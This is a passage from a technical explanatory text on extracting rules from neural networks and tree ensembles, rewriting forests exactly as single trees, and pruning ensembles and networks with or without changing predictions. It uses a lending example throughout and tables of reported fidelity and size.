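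Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a variant of DeepRED that uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5. In one artificial test, each example had ten features between 0 and 1, and belonged to the positive class if exactly one of the first two features was above 0.5. The DeepRED variant averaged about 9,150 rules with a fidelity of 88.1 per cent, and ECLAIRE averaged 87 rules with 91.4 per cent. They also ran C5.0 directly on the network's predictions, without access to the hidden layers. It found no rules, and always predicting one class gave a fidelity of 53 per cent. C5.0 chooses one split at a time, and splitting on either of the two relevant features brings no benefit until the data have been split on the other.

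ECLAIRE's advantage did not hold on every task. On a dataset of printed letters with 26 classes, C5.0 trained on the network's answers reached a fidelity of 60.3 per cent with 468 rules, while ECLAIRE reached only 55.7 per cent with 1,219. The DeepRED variant produced more than 16,000 rules and agreed with the network on 4.1 per cent of letters, about as often as random guessing would. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let ECLAIRE use the input features as an additional layer, its fidelity rose to 64.7 per cent, but the number of rules rose to 1,842.

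### Optimising the rules: CGXplain

Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, blamed much of the excess on the tree algorithms inside DeepRED and ECLAIRE. Their method, CGX, replaces them with column generation, a technique from linear programming. It looks for the set of rules that minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each rule and condition. There are too many possible rules to list, so CGX solves the problem for a few candidates, uses the solution to find another rule that would lower the total, adds it, and repeats until it finds no more such rules.

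The basic version of CGX runs this procedure once, using only the network's answers. The fuller version starts from the resulting rules and looks for corrections in each hidden layer. It learns rules that predict, from the layer's activations, where the current rule set and the network disagree. For each of these rules, it then searches for the combination of input conditions that best matches it. It adds that combination to the rule set only if fidelity improves, so at worst it ends with the same rules as the basic version.

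Hemker and colleagues tested both on the artificial task and on four real ones. The real tasks were distinguishing gamma rays from background radiation in telescope data (MAGIC), classifying breast tumours in two ways (MB-ER and MB-HIST), and predicting whether homeowners would repay a line of credit (FICO). The table gives the average fidelity and number of rules.

| Dataset | ECLAIRE | CGX, queries only | CGX, with hidden layers |
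|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | 91.4%, 87 rules | 92.4%, 3.6 rules | 92.4%, 3.6 rules |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392 rules | 90.4%, 5.0 rules | 91.5%, 7.4 rules |
| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93.7%, 4.2 rules | 94.7%, 5.9 rules |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.1%, 5.2 rules | 89.6%, 6.8 rules |
| FICO | unclear, 161 rules | 91.1%, 3.6 rules | 92.4%, 5.1 rules |

ECLAIRE's published fidelity (66.5 per cent) and accuracy (84.9 per cent) on FICO have probably been swapped. The network is only a little over 70 per cent accurate on this task, and the two versions of CGX are no more accurate than that.

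Small differences in fidelity in this table mean little. The ECLAIRE figures for the first four datasets are almost identical to those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which suggests that Hemker and colleagues reused them. If so, the methods were applied to different networks. The MB-HIST row is uninformative because about 91 per cent of those patients belong to one class, so a single rule that always predicted that class might agree with the network as often as any of these rule sets.

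The difference in size is too large for such problems to explain. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE has about 53 times as many rules as the fuller version of CGX. The artificial task is stronger evidence, because CGX solved it by querying alone, with fewer than four rules. C5.0 had therefore failed there because it searches one split at a time, not because it lacked access to the hidden layers. Across the five datasets, using the hidden layers added between 0 and 1.3 points to CGX's fidelity. Hemker and colleagues found that the gain was larger on harder tasks, which is plausible, but five datasets are weak evidence for it. The lender could reasonably start with a method that only queries the model.

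### Selecting rules from a tree ensemble

A forest consists of rules, one for each path through each tree, but there are far too many to read. A forest of 500 trees, each up to ten splits deep, can contain as many as 500 × 2¹⁰ = 512,000 rules. One can rewrite a whole forest as a single tree without changing any prediction, which the next section covers. The approximate approach is to collect the paths and keep only a few.

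Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, use answer set programming to choose a few rules from the candidates. The user states facts, constraints and goals, and a general-purpose solver searches for a solution. The facts here are the candidate rules and each rule's length, accuracy and coverage (the share of the data that meets its conditions). Takemura and Inoue exclude rules that have more than ten conditions or cover less than 2 per cent of the data. Further constraints can limit the number of rules per class, or exclude a rule when another is at least as good on both accuracy and coverage and better on one. The solver searches the remaining sets of rules for the one that best meets goals such as high average accuracy and little overlap between rules. A user with other priorities can change a line of the program and rerun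 it.

They compared the result with RuleFit, an older method that also starts from the paths of a forest. RuleFit puts the paths and the original features into one linear formula and uses a penalty to set most of the coefficients to zero. Both methods reduced forests with thousands of candidate rules to much smaller models:

| Dataset | Candidate rules in the forest | Selected rules | Fidelity of selected rules | Terms in RuleFit | Fidelity of RuleFit |
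|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in Congress | 2,555 | 1.0 | 60% | 301 | 97% |
| Car ratings | 13,027 | 1.0 | 79% | 478 | 98% |
| Credit, Australia | 3,178 | 1.0 | 81% | 51 | 96% |
| Credit, Germany | 13,488 | 2.0 | 85% | 393 | 81% |
| Credit, Taiwan | 15,976 | 1.8 | 91% | 110 | 98% |
| Income above $50,000 | 8,180 | 1.4 | 87% | 358 | 94% |

The single voting rule is hardly an explanation, because its published scores are what one would get by classifying everybody as a Democrat. Sixty-one per cent of the members in the data are Democrats. The income rules score higher, at 87 per cent, but they identify only a third of the people the forest places in the high-income class. Most people are in the other class, so the rules can miss many high-income cases and still agree with the forest most of the time.

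These scores are low partly because Takemura and Inoue had the solver select rules for their accuracy on the true classes, not for fidelity. They point out that adding fidelity as a goal might improve the scores. A very small rule set can still have high fidelity when the ensemble happens to contain the right path. From a boosted ensemble trained on the same voting data, the solver selected a single rule, with two conditions on average, that had a fidelity of 93 per cent.

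In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) accept a rule only if it agrees with the original model often enough. The original models are neural networks and other classifiers without trees, so the researchers first train a forest of 100 trees on the original model's answers, solely to generate candidate rules. They walk down each tree and stop at the first node whose rule meets the fidelity requirement, is short enough and covers enough cases. From these rules, they repeatedly choose the one that covers the most cases not yet covered, and stop when the next rule would add less than 0.5 per cent of the data.

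In one experiment, every rule had to agree with the original model on at least 85 per cent of the cases it covered. On nine of ten datasets, about 15 rules or fewer were enough, and they usually covered nearly all of the data. When the requirement approached 90 per cent, coverage dropped markedly on all ten because too few rules qualified. A rule set can therefore reach high fidelity by leaving out difficult cases. Yuan and colleagues report fidelity for each rule and coverage for the whole set, and a lender would need both numbers to know how much of the forest's behaviour the rules describe.

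### Forests and image classifiers in recent work

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two algorithms to extract rules from forests, boosted ensembles and neural networks. Both algorithms require the exact points where the model's answer can change. In a forest, the answer can change only at the thresholds in its trees. An ordinary network has no such thresholds, so Bologna and colleagues add a layer that creates them by rounding every input to one of a fixed number of values. The method therefore doesn't apply to a network already trained without this layer.

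Fidex explains one case by building a rule. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the threshold condition that most increases agreement with the model among the training examples the rule covers. It stops when agreement is complete, no condition helps, or the rule reaches a maximum length. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training example, then accepts the resulting rules one by one, starting with those that cover the most examples, until every training example is covered.

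| Task | Original model | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 25 small networks | 4.5 | 1.6 | 99.6% |
| Radar signals | Random forest | 28.8 | 2.4 | 98.5% |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 29.0 | 2.7 | 99.3% |
| Cracks in buildings | Image network | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 6,082 | 5.5 | 96.4% |
| Happy faces | Image network | 6,765 | 4.4 | 93.1% |

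On the small tabular datasets, a few dozen rules at most reproduce nearly all of the model's answers. The image networks need thousands, and each condition in a rule concerns the brightness of one pixel. A rule for "happy" might require a bright pixel where the teeth usually are and dark ones at the corners of the mouth. Bologna and colleagues illustrate three such rules, each covering only about 30 of the 28,709 training images. Extraction is also slow because the time it takes grows with the square of the number of training examples. In one example they give, it took about thirteen hours on 128 processors.

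These fidelities are not quite comparable with those of CGX or ECLAIRE, because when an input satisfies rules for different classes, FidexGlo keeps only the rules that agree with the original model. Its fidelity would presumably be lower if it had to resolve these conflicts without the model. This dependence is acceptable in a surrogate, but it would prevent the rules from replacing the model.

### How many rules a given fidelity takes

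A new rule changes the surrogate's answer only for the inputs it covers, so it can raise fidelity by at most their share of the data. The first few rules may each cover a tenth of the data or more, but later ones deal with small leftover groups. Suppose the lender's tree agrees with the forest on 94 per cent of applicants, and the remaining disagreements fall into groups that each contain one in a thousand applicants. Full agreement would then take 60 more rules. FidexGlo's digit rules follow this pattern. The three that Bologna and colleagues show in detail cover between 565 and 1,426 training images each, but there are 6,082 rules for 60,000 images, so the average rule can cover at most about ten images that no other rule covers.

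Past a certain point, then, extra rules raise fidelity very little. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset of 130,065 examples, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran C5.0 on the network's answers and got 94.1 per cent fidelity with 151 rules. ECLAIRE reached 94.6 per cent with 1,485 rules, about ten times as many. They also found that running ECLAIRE on half of the training data roughly halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point.

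Size and fidelity are less closely linked across different methods, since a poor search can produce a rule set that is both large and unfaithful. In Hemker and colleagues' results on MAGIC, the rule learner RIPPER, trained on the network's answers, produced 152 rules with a fidelity of 91.9 per cent. CGX produced seven rules with a fidelity within half a percentage point of RIPPER's. A large rule set may therefore mean that the model is complicated, or only that the extraction method used more rules than necessary, and the lender can't tell which without trying another method.

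Researchers have not agreed on how many rules are too many to read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider fewer than 50 easy to inspect, while Yuan and colleagues think hundreds are too many for people to compare and draw conclusions from. Neither figure comes from testing readers on rule sets of increasing size. Yuan and colleagues tested 24 students on a diagram of rules about loan defaults, and at least 22 answered correctly on most questions. But the students had to interpret or find individual rules, and all of them had experience with machine learning, so the test does not show that a loan officer could predict what the model would do with a new applicant.

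How hard a rule set is to understand also depends on the length of its rules and how they combine. A rule with 14 pixel conditions is harder to follow than one with two conditions on income and debt, and rules that vote, as ECLAIRE's do, cannot be understood one at a time. Reading the 6,082 digit rules once would take about 17 hours at ten seconds each. A set that large is still useful as a collection of local explanations, because a reader can look up the rules that apply to a single image and read five or six conditions, but it gives little idea of the model as a whole.

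## Rewriting a model without changing any prediction

A rule set extracted from a model usually disagrees with it on some inputs, and removing the last disagreements can take a great many rules. Other methods turn a forest into a single tree, drop trees from an ensemble or take neurons out of a network, with a proof that the new model is functionally identical to the original. This means that the class $g(x)$ predicted by the new model equals the class $b(x)$ predicted by the original for every possible input $x$.

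Two functionally identical models make the same prediction for every possible input, so they have the same accuracy on any dataset and the same error rate in every group of applicants. A fidelity of 100 per cent on test data is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a simplified forest agrees with the lender's original on all 1,000 test loans. If the two differed on 0.3 per cent of applicants, the test would still show no disagreement about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The lender therefore cannot confidently rule out 300 changed decisions among its next 100,000 applicants. It also learns nothing about kinds of applicant who are missing from the test data.

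Functional identity only guarantees that the two models predict the same classes, though. The vote to approve an applicant might be 400 to 100 in the original forest and 12 to 10 in the pruned one. A lender that also uses the votes, say to set interest rates, would need a stronger guarantee.

Nobody can test every possible input, because income alone can take infinitely many values. But a tree compares each feature with only a few thresholds, so a tree ensemble can distinguish only finitely many kinds of applicant. This makes it possible to prove that a rewritten ensemble gives the same prediction as the original for every input.

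### From a forest to a single tree

For example, a forest might have three very small trees and decide by majority vote. The first tree approves applicants with incomes above 30,000, the second approves those with incomes above 50,000, and the third approves those whose debts are at most 40 per cent of income. The three thresholds divide all possible applicants into six groups, and everyone in a group gets the same votes.

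| | Income up to 30,000 | Income 30,000 to 50,000 | Income above 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts up to 40% | Decline (1 vote to approve) | Approve (2 votes) | Approve (3 votes) |
| Debts above 40% | Decline (0 votes) | Decline (1 vote) | Approve (2 votes) |

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, call such groups cells. Any model that uses only these thresholds and gives the right class in all six cells is functionally identical to the forest. Vidal and colleagues look for the smallest single tree that does this, measuring size by depth or by number of leaves. (They took the name from Breiman and Shang, whose born-again trees only approximate the ensemble.)

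Their algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing the answers. Here the smaller problems concern regions, which are rectangular blocks of neighbouring cells. Let $\Phi(R)$ be the depth of the shallowest exact tree for region $R$. If every cell in $R$ has the same class, a single leaf is enough and $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise the tree must begin by cutting $R$ at some threshold $s$ into two smaller regions, $R_s^-$ and $R_s^+$, and the best choice gives

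$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_s \max\{\Phi(R_s^-),\ \Phi(R_s^+)\}.$$

If the tree in the example first splits at an income of 30,000, everyone below that is declined, so that side needs no further splits. The four cells above it contain three approvals and one refusal, which no single split can separate, so that side needs depth two and the whole tree depth three. Splitting first at 50,000 also gives depth three. If the tree splits on debts first, the low-debt side needs only a split at 30,000 and the high-debt side only a split at 50,000, so the depth is two. The exact tree amounts to a one-sentence lending policy: the minimum income is 30,000 for applicants with debts up to 40 per cent of income and 50,000 for everyone else. The forest already applies this policy, but it is harder to see in three separate votes.

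The number of cells and regions grows quickly. If feature $j$ has $h_j$ thresholds, then

$$\text{cells} = \prod_j (h_j + 1), \qquad \text{regions} = \prod_j \frac{(h_j+1)(h_j+2)}{2}.$$

The example has 6 cells and 18 regions. Ten features with nine thresholds each would give ten billion cells and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions. The algorithm can skip most of these regions because a region needs at least as deep a tree as any smaller region inside it. If one side of a split needs as much depth as the best tree found so far, the algorithm can abandon that split. When minimising depth, it can also find the best threshold for each feature by binary search.

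### Why no method is fast on every forest

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every forest unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They prove this by converting instances of 3-SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into forests. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether assigning true or false to each letter can satisfy all the clauses at once.

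A list of $k$ clauses can be turned into a forest with $k$ trees of depth three, each of which outputs "true" exactly when its clause holds, and $k - 1$ trees that always output "false". A majority of the $2k - 1$ votes is $k$, so the forest outputs "true" only when every clause holds. If no input satisfies every clause, the forest always outputs "false", and the smallest exact tree is a single leaf marked "false". An algorithm that always found the smallest exact tree would therefore solve 3-SAT. Checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is also NP-hard, because checking that single leaf would show whether the clauses can all be satisfied.

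This result concerns the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that better algorithms and hardware have made programs for solving such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, and that these programs now often find provably optimal solutions. For forests of ten trees, Vidal and colleagues needed an average of 7 seconds to find the exact tree of least depth and about four minutes to find the one with the fewest leaves. The time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees.

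They also give a faster version that produces an exact tree but not always the smallest. It samples 1,000 cells from a region and chooses the split that best separates their classes. If all the sampled cells have the same class, it creates a leaf only after a solver proves that the region's other cells have that class too. This took 0.28 seconds on average, and the trees were about a fifth larger.

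### Why an exact tree can be longer than the forest

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of three. COMPAS, which appears in several of the experiments below, contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They also simplified the least-depth tree by removing every split that had training cases on only one side. The table gives the resulting tree's number of leaves and accuracy, next to the figures for the forest and the exact trees.

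| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in exact tree of least depth | Fewest leaves in any exact tree | Leaves after removing unused splits | Accuracy of forest | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
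| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 | 0.804 | 0.803 |

On average, the exact tree of least depth has eleven times as many leaves as the forest it replaces. This is far below the theoretical upper limit. One can always build an exact tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For ten trees of depth three, this tree has a depth of 30 and up to about a billion leaves, whereas the least depth averaged 9.3 in the experiment.

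An exact tree can be so long because a vote describes a decision very compactly. Suppose a forest has nine trees, each with one split on a different yes-or-no feature, and approves anyone who passes at least five of the nine tests. The forest has 18 leaves in total. A single tree that makes the same predictions needs a separate path for every way of reaching five passes or five failures, so even the smallest one has 252 leaves. TREPAN uses m-of-n splits to avoid this problem. The problem didn't arise in the three-tree example because two of the trees tested the same feature.

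The other reason is that an exact tree must match the forest's predictions even for people who do not exist. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a patient recorded as both male and pregnant. The forest still assigns this patient a class, which may depend on the patient's other features, so the exact tree needs splits to reproduce those predictions.

Removing the unused splits cut the average from 567 leaves to 33, fewer than in the forest. When applied to the exact tree with the fewest leaves, the same step left only 16. The resulting tree agrees with the forest on every training case, because no training case reached the deleted branches. But it is no longer functionally identical to the forest, and the table shows that new cases did reach some of the deleted branches. On breast cancer, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so at least 0.7 per cent of the test predictions changed. Average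 accuracy barely changed, from 0.804 to 0.803. The smaller tree is probably worth the loss of exactness for someone who wants to read the forest's policy, but its fidelity then needs to be measured like that of any other surrogate.

Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, approximate the forest with a single tree because a tree that reproduces it exactly can grow too large to read. They fix the new tree's depth at the maximum depth of the forest's trees and use an optimiser to make it agree with the forest on as much of the training data as possible. To compensate for the tree's small size, they let each split combine several features, which makes the splits harder to understand.

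### Pruning an ensemble exactly

A lender that only wants a model that takes less compute can keep the forest and drop the trees it doesn't need. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPE (functionally identical pruning of ensembles), a method that removes trees and reweights the remaining votes without changing any prediction. It alternates between two steps.

The pruning step considers only a finite list of inputs, such as the training data. It looks for weights $w_m \ge 0$ that keep as few trees as possible while giving every listed input its original class. Let $s_m(x, c)$ be the score that tree $m$ gives to class $c$ for input $x$. For every input $x_i$ on the list, and every class $c$ other than the original one, $b(x_i)$, the weights must satisfy

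$$\sum_m w_m\, s_m(x_i, b(x_i)) \;\ge\; \sum_m w_m\, s_m(x_i, c) + 1.$$

The original class must therefore score higher than every other class. The 1 on the right is arbitrary, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction. Trees with a weight of zero are removed.

The search step then searches all possible inputs for one where the pruned and original ensembles predict different classes. A solver chooses one leaf in each tree so that a single applicant could reach all of them. Among the combinations to which the original gives class $y$, it looks for the one where the pruned ensemble's score for some other class exceeds its score for $y$ by the most. If the other class does score higher there, FIPE adds this input to the list and prunes again. If the solver proves that no such input exists for any pair of classes, the two ensembles predict the same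 class for every input and FIPE stops. It must stop eventually because the trees divide the inputs into finitely many cells.

Suppose FIPE starts from the three-tree forest above, and the training data cover every cell except the one for incomes between 30,000 and 50,000 with high debts. The tree that tests for an income above 30,000 matches the forest in every other cell, so the pruning step keeps it and drops the other two. The search step then finds an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 60 per cent, whom the forest declines and the single tree approves. Once FIPE adds this applicant to the list, the pruning step has to keep all three trees, and the next search finds no disagreement. Functional identity therefore requires all three trees, even though one gave perfect fidelity on the training data. FIPE can shrink a forest only when some of its trees are redundant. If the forest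 had contained ten copies of each tree, FIPE could have cut it from 30 trees to three.

Finding the smallest pruned ensemble is also NP-hard, by the same 3-SAT construction. Emine and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that minimises the sum of the weights instead of the number of trees. The search step is unchanged, so the pruned ensemble still makes the same predictions as the original, but it might not be the smallest one that does. On ensembles of 50 trees built with AdaBoost, the faster version produced ensembles of the same size as the exact version on ten of eleven datasets. On the slowest dataset, it took about two minutes instead of 75.

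Boosted ensembles contained a lot of duplication. When Emine and colleagues ran the faster version on ensembles of 1,000 AdaBoost trees with one split each, it kept an average of 79 trees. On COMPAS it kept 13. Their version of COMPAS has 12 yes-or-no features, and a tree with one split can test only one of them, so the 1,000 trees must repeat the same few tests. FIPE kept 13 trees there even when the ensemble started with only 50. On the FICO data, which had 17 yes-or-no features, it kept 18. It kept more trees on datasets with many numerical thresholds, such as 151 on a housing dataset.

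Emine and colleagues compared FIPE with three ordinary pruning methods, DREP, IC and IMD, which choose trees by criteria such as how much each one contributes to accuracy and how much it differs from the others. Each method had to keep the same number of trees as FIPE. The table gives averages for the ensembles of 1,000 trees.

| Method | Agreement with original ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
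| FIPE | 100% | 85.7% |
| DREP | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| IC | 82.9% | 79.0% |
| IMD | 35.0% | 38.3% |

At equal size, the best of the ordinary methods changed about one prediction in seven and lost five points of accuracy. But the comparison probably exaggerates how many predictions an ordinary method must change and how much accuracy it must lose. Ten of the eleven datasets have only two classes, so IMD did worse than random guessing, which suggests that it was badly suited to these ensembles. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) ran the same three methods on boosted ensembles of 30 trees with up to two levels of splits. On a diabetes dataset, the methods could keep accuracy close to the original's, but they still changed predictions.

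Changing the weights is important to FIPE's success. In one FICO ensemble, FIPE raised the weight of a tree added late in boosting from about 30 to about 1,300 to compensate for trees it had removed. The original ensembles also tended to become more accurate as they grew, though most of the added trees were unnecessary. Training a large ensemble and then pruning it without changing its predictions can therefore give a better model than training a small one.

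Deeper trees leave much less to remove. For ensembles of 200 trees, FIPE kept the following shares on average:

| Type of ensemble | Trees with one split | Trees of depth up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20% | 59% |
| Gradient boosting | 21% | 68% |
| LightGBM | 20% | 67% |
| XGBoost | 19% | 64% |

LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used programs for building boosted ensembles. A deeper tree draws finer distinctions, so it is more likely to decide the vote for some small group of inputs. When it does, FIPE has to keep that tree.

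### Removing neurons from a network

Neural networks need a different approach because their neurons compute weighted sums instead of only comparing features with thresholds. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) study networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get $g$, then outputs $\max(0, g)$, so it is "off" when $g$ is negative and passes $g$ on unchanged when $g$ is positive. Serra and colleagues look for neurons that are always in the same state.

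Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes $g = 2x_1 + x_2 - 4$. The largest possible value of $g$ is −1, so the neuron always outputs zero and deleting it changes no prediction. A neuron that is always on can sometimes be removed too. If two such neurons output $u = x_1 + x_2 + 1$ and $v = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3$, then $v = 2u + 1$. A neuron in the next layer that used $3v$ can use $6u + 3$ instead, and $v$ is no longer needed. If all the neurons in a layer are always on, the layer only adds and multiplies by constants, so it can be merged into the next layer.

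The inputs to a neuron beyond the first layer are outputs of other neurons, so they cannot take every combination of values. Serra and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each earlier neuron is on, to find the largest and smallest values that $g$ can reach. The guarantee is stronger than FIPE's in one way, because it preserves the network's numerical outputs as well as its classes. It holds only for inputs within the stated limits, but limits set at the darkest and brightest values a pixel can have cover every possible image.

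The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Without regularisation, no neuron could be removed from any of them. Serra and colleagues then trained the networks again with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which makes more neurons settle into one state. For networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, they found:

| Penalty during training | Accuracy | Reduction in network size |
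|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0% |
| Mild | 98.14% | 14.9% |
| Five times the mild penalty | 97.14% | 30.8% |

The mild penalty slightly improved accuracy and made the network compressible. The strong penalty lowered accuracy by about a point during training, and compression lowered it no further. Lossless compression may therefore not shrink a network that was trained without a penalty.

A follow-up, *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), speeds up the search by first running the training data through the network. A neuron that is on for one training example and off for another cannot be stable, so the solver only has to check states that the training data did not produce. This first pass takes a few seconds on graphics processors.

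### Guarantees for part of the input space

Exact methods use much of their computation on inputs that will never occur. Yajima and Matsui found that FIPE had to account for a person in an income dataset who had never married but was recorded as a wife, and who had 13.5 years of education but had only reached preschool. It also had to account for a COMPAS defendant with both no prior offences and more than three. Their method, PINE, runs the same loop as FIPE but searches for disagreements only among plausible inputs.

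PINE measures how plausible an input is with a simple probability model, fitted to part of the training data, in which each feature depends directly on at most one other. An input's score is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unusual inputs have high scores. PINE then scores some held-back cases and uses those scores to set a limit. With 99 held-back cases and a target of 90 per cent, the limit is the 90th smallest score. A new applicant drawn from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so the chance of falling within the limit is at least 90 per cent. Since PINE proves that the two ensembles agree on every input within the limit, they agree on the new applicant with at least that probability.

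On a diabetes dataset, with boosted ensembles of 30 trees, lowering the target had this effect:

| Method | Share of new cases the guarantee covers | Trees removed | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPE | All | 17.3% | 100.0% |
| PINE | At least 95% | 22.7% | 100.0% |
| PINE | At least 60% | 34.7% | 99.9% |
| PINE | At least 20% | 55.3% | 98.3% |

Across twelve datasets, lowering the target from 95 to 20 per cent raised the average share of trees removed from 44.6 to 67.8 per cent, while average fidelity fell only from 99.96 to 99.15 per cent. The 20 per cent target guarantees that at least a fifth of decisions will stay the same, which is much weaker than the measured result. That guarantee is of little use to a lender, who would have to rely on the fidelity measured on test data, as with ordinary pruning.

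The guarantee is also an average over all applicants, and PINE leaves out the unusual ones. An immigrant with a high income and no credit history may be a real applicant whose combination of features is rare in the data. Any changed predictions will fall on people like this, so fidelity could be 99 per cent overall but lower for a small group. Yajima and Matsui warn that the guarantee may weaken if the population changes, and that it fails if the solver runs out of time before finishing its proof. Depth is a problem here too, as PINE removed almost nothing on six of the twelve datasets with the 20 per cent target and trees of depth five.

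*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) also limits the guarantee to plausible inputs, and can exclude those on which the original ensemble is nearly undecided. The guarantee then covers only inputs for which the winning class leads every other by more than a chosen margin. In a two-class task where the scores add up to one, a margin of 0.1 means that the winning class must score above 0.55. PACE can also add new trees before pruning. It finds them by column generation, the technique that CGX uses to find rules, and keeps adding trees as long as they can lower the total weight needed to reproduce the original's predictions.

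Allowing a margin can greatly reduce the number of trees needed. From a forest of 100 trees of depth two on the FICO data, PACE kept 58 trees when it had to preserve every prediction and only three with a margin of 0.1. Adding new trees generally made less difference. With the same margin and a mild plausibility limit, pruning alone usually reduced forests of 100 trees to between two and eight, and PACE reduced them to between two and six. The new trees did help in some cases, such as on FICO with no margin but a stricter plausibility limit, where PACE kept four trees and pruning alone kept 18.

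Akkerman and colleagues argue that equally accurate models often disagree on borderline cases, so preserving the original model's answer there may only preserve an arbitrary choice. This is reasonable if the lender cares about accuracy, but less convincing if the lender wants to avoid changed predictions, because an applicant whom the forest declined by 51 to 49 might apply again and get a different answer. The lender could count its borderline applicants before deciding to ignore changes to their predictions.

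PACE also makes fully exact pruning more practical. FIPE looks for the input on which the two ensembles differ most, while PACE accepts any input on which they differ, which is easier to find. This made reaching functional identity up to 37 times faster in the least favourable setting, random forests of 50 trees with a depth of seven, and the gains were usually larger in other settings. For forests of 200 trees, FIPE's search finished within 20 hours on five of eleven datasets and PACE's on ten.

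### Smaller ensembles that nobody can read

FIPE and the lossless compression of networks show that pruning can shrink a model without changing any prediction, but the smaller model may still be unreadable. The 13 trees that FIPE kept on COMPAS are easy to read because each has one split. Together they form a scorecard in which each yes-or-no answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. XGBoost ensembles of 200 trees with a depth of up to three shrank to about 127 trees, each with up to eight leaves, and nobody could follow a vote among that many by hand. On the housing dataset, where gradient-boosted ensembles had 50 trees with the same maximum depth, the version of FIPE that finds the smallest ensemble kept 49 trees on average, and the faster version kept all 50.

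Exact pruning does not make a forest easier to explain either. The pruned forest gives every input the same class as the original, so the smallest tree that exactly reproduces its predictions is the same size. If the lender cut its forest from 500 trees to 300 this way, it would save computing time and no applicant would get a different decision. But it would still need a surrogate to understand those decisions, and fitting one to the smaller forest's predictions would produce the same tree as before.

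## Pruning and the predictions it changes

FIPE removes a tree only when it can prove that no prediction will change, so it sometimes keeps nearly all the trees. Ordinary pruning removes much more but allows some predictions to change. Engineers use it mostly on neural networks, to save memory and computing time, and usually judge the result by comparing accuracy before and after. A pruned network can be about as accurate as the original and still classify many inputs differently.

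### Training, removing and retraining

Pruning a network usually takes three steps. Engineers train the full network, remove the parts that seem to matter least, and retrain the remaining weights so that they can compensate. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fixed mask holds the removed weights at zero during retraining. Engineers can make all the cuts at once, or repeat the last two steps and cut a little more each time. Some methods choose which weights to remove before training starts, so the full network never has to be trained.

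Retraining can reverse much of the change that pruning makes to a network's predictions. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, pruned Laya, a network with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named answers. Deleting 12 of its 28 layers changed 44 per cent of its predictions on new items of the kinds it had trained on. After two more passes through labelled training data, the shortened network differed from the original on 9.7 per cent.

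Pruning can remove single weights or whole units, such as neurons or layers. Removing a single weight means setting it to zero. The table of weights keeps its shape and ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros, so the network takes less space in a compressed file but runs no faster. Removing a whole neuron makes the table smaller and the network faster, but it is less precise because it removes the neuron's important weights along with its useless ones. Khan and Tiwari tried both methods on Laya without retraining. Zeroing the smallest 10 per cent of the weights in its main layers changed 2.8 per cent of predictions. Removing the lowest-ranked 10 per cent of the neurons in those layers changed 18.3 per cent, although it deleted fewer weights.

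### Choosing what to remove

The simplest rule is to remove the weights closest to zero, since a small weight usually adds little to a neuron's sum. But some small weights matter a great deal. A better rule estimates how much the training loss (the average error that training minimises) would rise. If a weight changes by a small amount $\delta$, the loss $L$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\delta^2,$$

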